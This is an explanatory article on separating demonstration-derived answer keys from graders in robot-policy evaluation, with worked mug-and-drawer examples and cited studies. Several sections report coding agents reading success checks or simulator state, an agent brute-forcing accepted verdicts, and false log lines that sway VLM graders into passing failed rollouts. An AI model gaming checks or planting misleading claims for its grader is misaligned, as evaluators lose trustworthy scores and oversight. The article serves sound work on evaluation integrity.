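# Separating Demonstration-Based Answer Keys from Graders in Robot Evaluation

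## How robot policies are graded

A robot policy is the system that turns a robot's observations and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", into movements. It may be a trained neural network or a program written by a software agent. Researchers measure a policy by having it attempt a task many times and counting the successes. Someone or something must judge whether each attempt succeeded, using a standard of success called the answer key. Evaluators can work out a key from demonstrations, which are recorded performances of the task by a person, a script or another robot. If information from the demonstrations or the key leaks, the published score can overstate what the robot can do.

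A rollout is one attempt, from the starting scene to the end of the episode. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe it as the dominant measure in robot learning and complain that researchers often report it without explaining what they counted as success. In their own tests, three policies had to flip a pancake with a pair of robot arms and serve it on a plate. They succeeded in 15 of 18, 11 of 17 and 4 of 23 rollouts. The policy with 4 successes flipped the pancake all 23 times but mostly failed to pick it up afterwards. If the answer key had required only the flip, that policy's success rate would have been 100% instead of 17%.

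Beyond the main goal, an answer key therefore has to specify the end state, any events that must happen on the way, their order if it matters, and the tolerances. Three of the same researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two judged the attempt a failure and the third judged it a success.

### People, programs and learned models

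A grader is whatever turns a rollout into a verdict, such as a person watching the robot or a video of it. People can judge almost any task and can apply common sense where the answer key has a gap, but their time is expensive and their expectations can bias the result. *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for comparing policies on real robots in many places, addresses this bias by blinding the evaluator. The evaluator requests two policies from a central server, arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which.

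In simulation, a short program can grade a policy. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so the program only has to test whether, say, the mug's coordinates fall inside the drawer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, gives the LIBERO benchmark as a typical case. Each task has a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state, and the success rate is the fraction of episodes that meet it. The condition can also cover what must not happen. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 90 physical puzzles, in which each task has a set of goal states G and a set of forbidden states F. A rollout with states s₀, s₁, s₂, … succeeds if sₜ ∈ G at some step t within the time limit and sₖ ∉ F for every k ≤ t. For example, the robot may have to take a ring off its post without any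 part hitting the floor first.

Such a check takes almost no compute. It works because it uses privileged information, meaning facts that the evaluator or simulator has but the deployed robot would not. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) divides its data this way. The robot can use camera images, joint readings and the instruction, while exact object positions, contacts, the success check and expert trajectories are privileged. A grader can legitimately use privileged information. With a physical robot, though, the grader has only camera-based estimates of object positions, so the short program is less reliable.

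Learned models can do this grading, mainly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf VLM to grade videos of real robots. For the task "place the marker in a cup", the VLM receives sampled frames and three yes-or-no questions: did the robot grasp the marker, did it pick the marker up, and did the marker go into the cup? The answers give a score between 0 and 1. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a VLM to grade videos generated by a world model. The VLM gets 32 frames and the instruction, the same information a human rater would have, but not the caption that guided the video's generation.

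By grading automatically and not resetting the scene between attempts, Sandhu and colleagues cut active human work from four hours to five minutes per 100 rollouts and raised each robot station's output from about 15 rollouts an hour to 23. But a learned grader has to judge the facts from pixels, and a gripper may be covering the part that matters. Wan and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern, where you can infer less about the task from a good verdict as verdicts become easier to get and more plentiful.

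### The three sides of an evaluation

Whichever grader an evaluator picks, the evaluation has the same three parts, and each has something it ought to hand over.

| Side | What it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference side | The demonstrations, and the making of the answer key | The key, to the grader |
| Policy side | The policy, and the people who develop it | The rollout, to the grader |
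| Grading side | The grader and its inputs | The verdict, to the report |

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator tells a two-armed robot to put a mug in a drawer and close it. The cabinet has three drawers. In all twenty of the evaluator's demonstrations, the demonstrator happens to use the right hand and the top drawer, but the instruction mentions neither. A sensible answer key requires only that the mug ends up inside a drawer and that the same drawer ends up closed. The grader needs those two conditions and a recording of the rollout, but not the demonstrations. The robot needs the instruction and its own sensors, and should not have access to the key.

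Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend dividing the work among people in a similar way. The designer of the behaviour should write the success criteria, and someone else should apply them, because a second reader notices what the wording leaves open. They also recommend that demonstrators not serve as evaluators, because people who have spent weeks steering a robot by hand know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

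Policies are often properly given demonstrations as training data. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, describe a simulated task called press_by_number, in which the robot must press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of red presses. The success criteria include that rule, but the instruction does not. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations has seen the blue presses many times. An agent that starts from the instruction has no way of knowing about them, and on a real robot it would get at most a verdict afterwards. Whether giving a policy demonstrations counts as a leak therefore depends on what the evaluator meant to share. The policy may learn from them if the benchmark provides them for training and its makers report this, but the same files are a leak if the evaluator meant to test whether a robot can act on an instruction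 alone.

### Two harmful flows

An evaluator may give the grader reference material beyond the criteria it needs. Suppose the evaluator tries to help a VLM grader by adding the last frame of a demonstration, which shows a bare table and a closed top drawer. In one rollout, the robot opens the top drawer with its right hand, knocks the mug off the far edge of the table and out of the camera's view, and pushes the drawer shut. The final image closely matches the demonstration, so the VLM passes the rollout. Given only the two conditions, the VLM would have had to find the moment when the mug went into the drawer, and there was none. The extra frame can also make a successful rollout look wrong if the robot follows its instructions but uses its left hand and the middle drawer.

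The policy or its developers can also gain access to the key or the grader. For example, the key might count a drawer as closed if it is less than three centimetres open at the end, because some of the demonstrators did not shut it fully. Suppose the robot drops the mug in at an angle, the handle catches on the frame, and the drawer jams two and a half centimetres open. A policy that has only the instruction pulls the drawer open again to free the mug and runs out of time. A coding agent that has read the three-centimetre figure stops there, and the report counts a success even though the drawer is still open.

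Developers can do much the same by hand. If they learn that the demonstrations and the test scenes share one cabinet in one position, they can program a single reach to where the top handle always is, and the robot will pass without being able to find a drawer.

### Why the problem is pressing in 2026

In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues could still assume that a person would stand beside the physical robot throughout an evaluation, and they asked that person to fill in a form. Sandhu and colleagues have since used a VLM to grade more than 3,000 real-robot rollouts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a physical setup that ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that volume, nobody watches most of the recordings, and a stray demonstration frame in the grader's prompt will bias every verdict in the batch before anyone has reason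 to check.

The policies have changed too. According to Li and colleagues, general-purpose coding agents, which software engineers use to write and repair code, began working inside robot environments in 2026. On a robot, a coding agent writes a control program, runs it, looks at the result and revises the program. Unlike a network that maps camera images to joint movements, it can also open files. Li and colleagues note that such an agent can therefore read the success check in a simulated benchmark, which is ordinary code.

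Wang and colleagues tested seven of these agents, and their results give some idea of how much access helps. Each puzzle has two versions. In one, the agent can read the simulator's code and full state and restart without limit, and the task file names the success function. In the other, it has only sensor readings and a single attempt. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86% of the puzzles with full access and 43% without. This gap reflects the value of retries as well as privileged information. Wang and colleagues publish the two figures as answers to different questions, so the difference is not leakage. But if an agent in the restricted version gained full access without the evaluator knowing, the evaluator would report the wrong figure.

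*ETA* (2026) warns that without a boundary, a powerful coding model could "solve" a benchmark by inspecting hidden state. Builders of other systems evidently take this possibility seriously. *HexaShell* (2026) runs an agent's code in a sandbox with no access to the simulator, the task code or the layouts. The rules of *DeCoNav-Act* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robots, keep reference trajectories and evaluator logs out of the policy's workspace.

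### Leakage, grader error and exploitation

Leakage is easy to confuse with other causes of a wrong score. The jammed drawer can illustrate all of them.

If a policy has no knowledge of the three-centimetre tolerance, and the grader passes a drawer that happens to stick at two and a half, the grader has made an ordinary error and no information has leaked. If developers train a policy over thousands of rollouts with the grader's verdict as its reward, drawers left slightly open get the same reward as closed ones and take less pushing, so training gradually favours leaving them open. The policy is then exploiting a flawed grader, but it never had access to the key, and the developers meant it to learn from the verdicts. There is a leak only if the agent found the tolerance in a file or the developers passed it on.

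An evaluator can estimate a grader's ordinary error by having people re-grade a sample, as Sandhu and colleagues did when they compared 1,454 of their VLM's answers with human judgments. Wan and colleagues warn that such an estimate holds only for rollouts produced without access to the score. Once a policy is optimized for the score, one rare kind of failure that the grader accepts can make the score useless, however high the average agreement was.

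Leakage can inflate a success rate even when every verdict is correct, so a better grader will not fix it. For example, the file with the answer key might also list the mug's exact coordinates in the test scene. An agent could read them, move the arm there without using the camera, and put the mug in the drawer and close it. The grader would be right to pass the trial, but it would be wrong to conclude that the robot can find a mug.

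Some cases are hard to classify. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) let an unmodified coding agent control simulated robots and gave it unlimited use of a success check. Its programs passed the check on all 50 tabletop tasks in one set, but the researchers recorded two of the passes as failures. One program had accessed the simulator's internal state, which is leakage by any definition. The other had searched exhaustively over final poses. This search used only verdicts that the agent was allowed to request, but with enough of them the agent could find an accepted answer without working out how to do the task. An automated review had flagged both programs. The researchers did not check a sample of the programs that the review had let through, so they do not know how many similar ones it missed.

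## How demonstrations are turned into an answer key

A demonstration shows one way to succeed at a task, but not which parts of it were necessary, so an evaluator has to work that out to make an answer key. The evaluator chooses demonstrations, extracts end states and events, sets tolerances, writes criteria, checks them against recordings, and freezes the final version.

### Making a key for the mug task

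The evaluator first watches all twenty recordings, because demonstrators make mistakes. Suppose that in three of them the demonstrator let go early and left the drawer between two and three centimetres open. If the evaluator kept those three as examples of success, the key would have to allow a three-centimetre gap, the loose tolerance that let the jammed drawer pass. The evaluator therefore sets them aside. In the remaining seventeen, the gap never exceeds half a centimetre.

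The end state comes from comparing the scene before and after. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a system that does this with a single demonstration, noting which properties of which objects changed. With several demonstrations, an evaluator can keep only the changes that all of them share. *Symskill* (2025), which presents a method for learning robot skills, cuts each demonstration into segments and groups the ones that match. If s₀ and s₁ are the sets of facts that hold before and after a segment, the facts that this kind of segment brings about are

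add = ⋂ (s₁ \ s₀),

meaning everything that is true afterwards but not before, in every segment of the group. If the evaluator treats each mug recording as one long segment, the formula gives a single new location for the mug, the top drawer. It does not give "the drawer is closed", because the drawer was also closed at the start. A key built from this comparison alone would pass a robot that left the drawer wide open. Shorter segments recover the missing fact, since the drawer goes from open to closed within the last one.

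Software can also extract events and their order from the recordings. *SparTa* (Röfer, Heppert and Valada, 2026) describes a program that searches for objects whose movements predict each other, which suggests that one is carrying or pushing the other. It logs an event whenever an object joins or leaves the group that a hand is moving, and matches these events across demonstrations. On 950 demonstrations of 27 tasks, it found all the expected events in the right order about 85% of the time.

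For the mug, the events would be that the drawer opens, the hand lifts the mug, the mug comes to rest in the drawer and the drawer closes. The order is the same in every demonstration, but only because a demonstrator using one hand has to open the drawer before picking up the mug. A two-armed robot could hold the mug in one hand and open the drawer with the other. Röfer and colleagues' program always outputs a single fixed sequence, even if the demonstrations differ in order, so a person has to decide whether the order matters. It does not matter here, and the evaluator can leave out the events altogether, since a mug cannot get into a drawer that never opened.

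Next come the tolerances. Half a centimetre was the largest gap, so the evaluator allows one. The drawer should also stay shut, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework from Holiday Robotics for testing factory robots in simulation, has a simple device for this. Let bₜ be 1 if a condition holds at step t and 0 if it does not. A counter

rₜ = bₜ(rₜ₋₁ + 1)

goes up by one while the condition holds and drops to zero when it fails. The condition counts as met once the counter reaches a chosen number, so a drawer that bounces open again does not pass. A hand could also be holding the drawer shut. *SkillWeaver* (2026) reports a similar gap in an existing benchmark, whose success rule counted robots that put an object on its target but never let go. The fix was to require that the gripper had released the object.

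The resulting key keeps much less than the demonstrations contain:

| | In the seventeen demonstrations | In the key |
|---|---|---|
| Mug at the end | In the top drawer | Inside any one drawer |
| Drawer at the end | Open by 0.5 cm at most | The same drawer is open by less than 1 cm, with no hand touching it, for one second |
| Order of events | Drawer opens before the hand lifts the mug | Any |
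| Hand | Right | Either or both |
| Time taken | 20 to 35 seconds | Up to two minutes |

No calculation on the recordings could have produced the right-hand column, because all seventeen are consistent with a rule that the mug must go in the top drawer. The evaluator knows that any drawer is acceptable from the words "a drawer" in the instruction, or from asking the person who wrote it.

Holiday Robotics tested how much it helps for language models to ask a user questions before writing a key. Four models wrote keys for a task in which a robot moves a tote from a pallet onto a conveyor, and the team compared the keys' verdicts with labels on 15 recordings, four of them successes. When the models wrote keys directly, 6 of 12 passed automatic checks that the key would run and that it wouldn't report success unless the robot acted. With feedback from those checks, all 12 passed, but the feedback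 corrected none of the 21 cases in which a key had misjudged a recording. Some of these errors came from conditions the models had added, and others from ambiguity about when the job was complete. When the models first asked a simulated user questions, such as whether the job ended on the belt or at the entrance to an X-ray tunnel, and how far the tote could tilt, their keys agreed with every label the team assessed. The test covered one task with few recordings, and the simulated user always had a correct answer, which real users may not.

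The mug key needs a similar check. It should pass the seventeen demonstrations and fail the three that the evaluator set aside. But a key that required the right hand would give the same results, so the evaluator also needs recordings of good attempts that look different, such as one with the left hand and the middle drawer. The evaluator then freezes the key, because changing it partway through a comparison like the one Sandhu and colleagues ran between five policies would make the comparison unfair.

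### Resemblance or outcome

The mug key checks an outcome. An evaluator could instead skip most of the work above and measure how closely a rollout resembles a demonstration. Let xₜ be the mug's position at time t in the rollout and x*ₛ its position at time s in the demonstration. The key compares each moment of the rollout with the closest demonstrated position within a short window w, and takes the worst mismatch:

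D = maxₜ min ‖xₜ − x*ₛ‖, over all s with |s − t| ≤ w.

The rollout passes if D ≤ ε, for some threshold ε. An outcome key has conditions c₁, …, cₙ on the state of the scene, and the rollout passes if

c₁(xₜ) ∧ c₂(xₜ) ∧ … ∧ cₙ(xₜ)

holds at some time t within the limit, where xₜ now stands for the whole state, including the drawers and hands.

Suppose ε is 5 cm and the drawers are 20 cm apart. If a robot puts the mug in the middle drawer with its left hand and closes the drawer, the mug ends up 20 cm from its position in the demonstration, so the path key fails the rollout, but the outcome key passes it. The reverse happens if the robot follows the demonstration closely but the top drawer jams 2.5 cm open. The mug then stops 2.5 cm short of its demonstrated position, and the path key passes the rollout while the outcome key fails it.

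*From Events to Reasoning* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar case with a symbolic reasoning program rather than a robot. Lyu and Wang checked 48 problems both for whether the answer was correct and properly supported and for whether the program had performed a prescribed series of operations. On two problems, the program passed the first check but failed the second. In one of these, it had completed a valid path but also carried out other permitted operations, so the exact-trajectory scorer rejected it. These two cases show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen with robots.

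There is also a middle course, which is to compare the rollout with a demonstrated end state but only in the respects that matter. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, treat the state of a scene as a list of numbers and use a second list, q, to mark the relevant ones with 1 and the rest with 0. The distance between a state s and a goal state g is then

d(s, g) = (1/n) Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)²,

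where n is the number of ones in q, and the robot succeeds if d falls below a tolerance. They used this rule for training. On simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained to reproduce entire goal states, including the position of the robot's own arm, succeeded 24.5% of the time on average, and policies trained with the selective rule succeeded 55.0% of the time. In a maze where position was nearly all there was to match, the two did equally well. For the mug, though, this is still too strict. Even if q marks only the mug's position, g puts the mug in the top drawer, so the evaluator would need a separate goal for each drawer and a rule that any of them will do.

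Resemblance makes sense when the motion itself matters. *DexEngine* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts recordings of human hands into training data for robots, so the robot should move the object as the person did. Its simulator ends an attempt once the object strays from every recorded position in a short window around the current moment. An outcome key can also include parts of the route if the task needs them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, the tote must have been upright on the belt before it enters the X-ray tunnel, but the robot can get it there in any way.

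### What a key inherits from its demonstrations

The hand, the drawer and the order of events were easy to spot in the mug recordings, but other details can get into an answer key without anyone deciding to include them.

Demonstrations can determine how long a robot is allowed to take. LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, sets time limits for the LIBERO benchmark just above the length of the longest demonstration. According to Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, this leaves as few as fifteen steps to spare out of 520 on the longest tasks. A robot that drops an object and picks it up again may therefore run out of time, even though the original benchmark set no such limits. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the limit, the success rates of three policies on these tasks rose by between 2.3 and 3.7 percentage points. Most of the failures remained, so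 the limit lowered the scores but was not the main problem.

Demonstrators' habits and accidents also end up in the answer key. Röfer and colleagues found that their program recorded accidental bumps against a cabinet door as steps of the task. In demonstrations of moving food from a plate to a tray in a microwave, the robot often nudged the plate or the tray, and the program merged those nudges with the real steps.

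Demonstrations that vary too little can also leave it unclear what a goal position is relative to. In two of Röfer and colleagues' tasks, the demonstrators moved objects to or between two possible places whose relative position hardly changed, so the program could not tell which place was the reference. The mug recordings have the same weakness. The cabinet never moves, so "inside the drawer" and "at these coordinates in the room" describe all seventeen end states equally well. If the evaluator writes down the coordinates and someone later shifts the cabinet by thirty centimetres, every good rollout will fail under that key.

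An answer key can also reject correct behavior because of the object's appearance or the camera's position in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations used a white mug and the key identifies the mug by its appearance, the key may fail a robot that correctly stores a blue one. If the camera could see into the top drawer but not the bottom one, a key that requires a clear view of the mug inside the drawer will reject every use of the bottom drawer.

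Most of these details make the key too strict, so the robot scores lower than it should. The three-centimetre gap makes the key too lenient, because the robot is allowed to be as careless as the demonstrators were. An evaluator who looks only for inflated scores will miss the cases where the key is too strict.

### Rubrics with partial credit

The keys described so far give a yes or a no. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robots from video, objects that this does not distinguish a failure near the final step from one with little progress. A rubric avoids this problem by giving points for each step.

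Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, a set of models for labelling robot videos, use rubrics that list the steps of a task in order. Each step has between two and five levels with fixed scores, and the highest scores add up to one. In their example, a robot has to cut an apple in half. It gets 0.2 for touching the apple without grabbing it and 0.4 for a firm grasp. Picking up the knife is worth up to 0.3 and cutting the apple another 0.3, with half marks for dropping the knife or cutting only part of the way. The grader must choose one of the listed scores for each step and cannot award anything in between. The total is the sum

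R = ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷₙ,

where ŷⱼ is the score for step j. A robot that holds the apple firmly and picks up the knife but never cuts would get 0.7.

A rubric for the mug in this format might look as follows:

| Step | Levels |
|---|---|
| 1. Open a drawer | 0: not opened; 0.1: opened too little for the mug; 0.2: opened far enough |
| 2. Put the mug in | 0: mug not lifted; 0.2: lifted but not in the drawer; 0.5: in the drawer |
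| 3. Close the drawer | 0: not moved; 0.15: partly closed; 0.3: closed |

The jammed drawer now gets 0.85, which seems fair. But the robot that knocked the mug off the table and closed an empty drawer gets 0.5, because it did the first and last steps properly. The evaluator can fix this by changing the last level to "closed with the mug inside". The apple rubric has a different problem, since a robot that halves the apple without grasping it would get at most 0.8 despite completing the task. An evaluator who includes a step in a rubric assumes that success requires it, and one who works from demonstrations can easily include too many steps.

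### When demonstrations fall short of the key

The RoboEval Challenge, held at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), shows what can happen when a competition combines required stages with a standard taken from demonstrations. Policies controlled a simulated two-armed robot in eight tasks. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, the report on the winning entry, gives the formula. The outcome is

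O = 0.7 × success + 0.3 × share of stages reached,

and the score for the task is

0.4 O + O(0.3 S + 0.2 E + 0.1 C),

where S, E and C rate safety, efficiency and coordination on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark's own software defines the stages. The ratings for behaviour compare the policy with the median successful human demonstration.

Larchenko replayed the organisers' demonstrations under the challenge's rules:

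| Task | Demonstrations | Succeeded | Reached every stage | What was usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackBox | 99 | 98 | 2 | Holding the box flaps with the fingers |
| StackTwoBlocks | 141 | 135 | 1 | Holding both blocks at once |
| LiftTray | 154 | 100 | 100 | Lifting the tray high enough before the recording ended |
| RotateValve | 115 | 115 | 115 | Nothing |

In PackBox, the demonstrators pushed the flaps shut instead of holding them. In StackTwoBlocks, nearly all of them used one arm and never picked up the second block, so they reached only two of the three stages. A policy that copied these demonstrations perfectly would get O = 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.9, and its task score could not exceed 0.9 even with full marks for behaviour.

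A policy that reaches every stage loses points too, because the stages require both arms but the efficiency standard comes from one-armed demonstrations, which take a shorter path. Larchenko's policy took a path of 1.06 metres, compared with the demonstrations' median of 0.80. Under the challenge's rules, a value v that is worse than the reference r scores (r + c)/(v + c), with c equal to a tenth of r, so this path would score about 0.77 instead of 1. In RotateValve, the demonstrations make the standard more lenient. The median demonstrator bumped the valve six times, so a policy that averages six bumps loses no points for them.

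Larchenko worked around the missing stages by writing programs that read the objects' exact positions from the simulator and generate complete demonstrations for training. For a future version of the challenge, he suggests computing the standards only from demonstrations that reach every stage. He also questions the stages themselves, since a person would not normally hold two blocks at once to stack them. Reconsidering the stages seems the better place to start. If 140 of 141 human-guided attempts skip a requirement and almost all of them still stack the blocks, the requirement probably does not belong in a test of stacking blocks.

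When a demonstration fails outright on replay, an evaluator should be slower to blame the key or the demonstrator, because the replay itself may be at fault. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that only 1,777 of 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations ended in success when the simulator repeated their recorded actions. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) reports 105 successes in a smaller sample of 120 and attributes the failures to unreliable replay. Small differences in how a simulator handles contact can make a gripper miss an object that it originally caught. *La-JEPA* also notes that in newer versions of the simulator, a bowl in one task has already slipped from its place when the episode begins. In such cases the original recording may show a good demonstration, so the evaluator should check the recording before discarding the demonstration or loosening the key to let it pass.

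## What happens when the grader sees reference material

Once the key is frozen, the evaluator has to decide whether to show the grader anything else, such as a model answer, a frame from a demonstration or the robot's own log. Some researchers have found that language models grade much more accurately when they can see the solution. Others have found that graders given a hint about the outcome tend to report that outcome, even if the evidence contradicts it. The gain in accuracy depends on conditions that are common in maths exams but unusual in robot videos.

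### The case for showing the grader the answer

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the hardest tests for language models are also too hard for the language models that grade them. Two models answer the same question, and a third, the grader, picks the better answer or calls a tie. The grader also sees privileged information, which could be a worked solution, a description of an image in the question, or guidelines on what a good answer should contain.

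On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions where the grader has to pick the answer that people preferred, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% overall, and from 80.6% to 89.7% on the difficult chat questions. Zhou and colleagues also had human experts compare 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts and the experts' was 0.34 without the worked solution and 0.71 with it. A program that only checked final answers reached 0.60. On questions about images, a reference answer helped more than anything else, and human graders improved with the extra material too, though by less than the models.

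Some of the RewardBench gain may have come from the benchmark's own labels. For its chat and safety questions, Zhou and colleagues had a model write guidelines from 20 rated answers per category, then used those guidelines to grade the whole category. The extra information also did not change the grader's bias toward its own answers. About 45% of its errors on image questions fitted that bias, with or without the information.

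A worked solution helps a grader if the solution is correct, any good answer has to agree with it, and the grader can see the whole answer it is grading. A maths problem usually meets all three conditions. In the mug task, the grader understands what a mug in a closed drawer is but has difficulty seeing whether the mug ended up there in this rollout. A demonstration can't help with that because it shows a different attempt. The maths result is therefore a good reason to give a robot grader the answer key, but only a weak reason to include the recordings the key is based on.

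### References that are wrong or too narrow

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how graders handle a wrong reference answer. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. For each question, they wrote one response that agreed with the true answer and one that agreed with the false one. They told 13 language models to grade by the reference alone, so the correct verdict was to accept the response that matched it, even if that response was false.

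Many of the models didn't follow the false reference. When the false answer was a random one of the same type, such as one person's name for another's, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the models, the typical error was to reject a response that matched the false reference. The models followed more believable false answers more often, and GPT-4o did so 77.1% of the time. GPT-5 followed nearly all false answers of both kinds, with 95.3% accuracy for random ones and 98.1% for believable ones. Firmer instructions helped GPT-4o somewhat, but asking it to reason step by step made it override the random answers on science questions even more often.

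Lee and colleagues treat these overrides as a defect, which they are if the reference is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. But if the answer key contains a mistake, a grader that follows it as closely as GPT-5 does will apply that mistake to every rollout. Robot graders probably override the key even less often, because a VLM has no prior knowledge of which drawer the evaluator had in mind. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that models followed false references more often on fast-changing facts, where their prior knowledge was weaker.

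A reference can also be correct but too narrow. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), language models graded 624 answers to factual questions using lists of accepted answers. They wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. On 26 correct answers missing from the lists, graders with only the list gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders with independently retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Similarly, a grader that treats the demonstrations as a complete list may give too low a score when a robot puts the mug in the middle drawer.

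Other hints concern the outcome of the particular attempt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI agent that could run its own checks while grading a database transfer. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert, the agent confirmed the same 200 rows but gave 0.70 and failed the transfer. This is a single case. Even irrelevant labels can affect a grader's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 between two answers to the same question shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30% toward the "newer" one.

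### How a VLM grader reaches a verdict

A VLM grader usually receives the instruction, the key or a question based on it, and a sample of frames from the recording. In a two-minute mug rollout, 12 evenly spaced frames are about 11 seconds apart, but a mug can fall off the table in less than one second, so the grader often has to infer what happened between frames.

The model then processes the text and the images together and predicts the words of a verdict. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, presents a grader in which this last step is easy to see. The model computes a score z₁ for the word "true" and a score z₀ for the word "false". The probability of success is

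p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)],

where b₀, b₁ and T are fixed constants that adjust the probabilities. A rollout passes if p is at least 0.5.

Everything in the prompt can affect the same two scores, and the formula doesn't separate the effect of the frames from the effect of the reference material. If the frames plainly show the mug in the drawer, z₁ should be far above z₀, and an extra sentence or picture will rarely change the verdict. If the gripper hides the mug, the two scores may be close, and even a small effect from the reference material can change the verdict.

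A grader can rely on expectations instead of evidence when something happens between frames or behind an obstruction, when a word in the key is vague, or when two cameras seem to disagree. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives examples from the reasoning of one VLM, Gemma-4-31B. In one rollout, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and the model passed the attempt. In another, a bunch of grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other cameras showed it on the table, and the model again reported success. In a third, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported seeing the apple inside.

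These graders had no demonstration or log. The instruction alone may have been enough, because "put the apple in the bowl" already describes the expected ending. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that vision-language models are known to rely too heavily on text, but that the effect on grading was still unclear.

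### A false line in the robot's log

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, measured this effect on robot videos. They drew 240 short clips from a human-labelled collection. In half of them the robot was approaching its goal, and in the other half it was losing progress, for example by dropping something it had picked up. Three VLMs saw the instruction and up to 12 frames of each clip and had to say whether the robot was gaining or losing progress.

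Zhao and Yang then added one sentence to the prompt, presented as a line from the robot's log. In some prompts the sentence was a claim that the robot was making progress on the task, and in others that it was losing progress. As a control, they used a neutral sentence of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames, to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of adding any text. They also repeated the original question without a log line, because a model can change its answer for no apparent reason.

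Of the 120 clips that showed progress, 97 came from the start of an episode, compared with 3 of the 120 that showed a loss. A model could therefore guess correctly from signs that a clip came early in an episode. To reduce this problem, Zhao and Yang also played every clip backwards, which should turn a loss into progress. Their main results include only clips that the model judged correctly in both directions.

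| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.7 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips showing a loss, judged correctly both ways | 95 | 74 | 91 |
| Verdict changed to progress with the false log line | 16 | 17 | 32 |
| Verdict changed with the neutral line | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdict changed on simply asking again | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of the false line compared with the neutral one | 9.5 points | 18.9 points | 35.2 points |
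| Same effect on the 56 clips that all three models judged correctly | 1.8 points | 16.1 points | 21.4 points |
| Effect of a false "losing ground" line on clips showing progress | 12.5 points | 38.0 points | 56.3 points |

The neutral line never changed GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments, but the false line affected it more than any other model. A grader can therefore look very stable in ordinary tests and still be swayed by a misleading log. The effects were smaller on the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly, and Gemini's nearly disappeared. These were probably the clearer clips, which would fit the idea that text matters most when the images are ambiguous. The last row shows that false text can lower a score as well as raise it, and on these clips the lowering effect was even stronger.

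Zhao and Yang also tried a stronger version, to approximate what a policy might learn to write if the grader's verdict were its reward. Another model wrote eight different claims that the task was complete and eight unrelated lines about the software. For each clip showing a loss, the researchers took the first claim that changed the verdict and asked the grader again to see if the change held. For Qwen, the change held on 37 of 73 clips, compared with 7 for the unrelated lines. For Gemini, the claims had no detectable effect, working on 6 of 63 clips compared with 8 for the unrelated lines. The researchers did not run this test on GPT-6.1 Sol.

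In one of these clips, the robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate. Given only the frames, Qwen correctly answered that the right arm "remains open and does not grasp it". When it was also given a log line indicating success, it answered that the log "confirms the successful completion of the task". In 29 of Qwen's 37 reversals, the last frame clearly contradicted part of the claim, and in the other 8 the frames were inconclusive.

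A one-line warning that the log might be inaccurate removed most of the effect of the fixed lines, cutting GPT-6.1 Sol's changed verdicts from 32 to 1. Zhao and Yang also tested two longer prompts on Gemini and Qwen. The first had the model describe the visible changes before answering, and the second added an instruction to follow the frames wherever they conflicted with the log.

| Prompt | Accuracy with a false log: Gemini (loss / progress) | Accuracy with a false log: Qwen (loss / progress) | Gain from a true log on loss clips: Gemini | Gain from a true log on loss clips: Qwen |
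|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% / 83% | 58% / 44% | 11.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Warning | 91% / 94% | 81% / 82% | −1.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Describe first | 77% / 78% | 51% / 61% | 7.5 points | 32.5 points |
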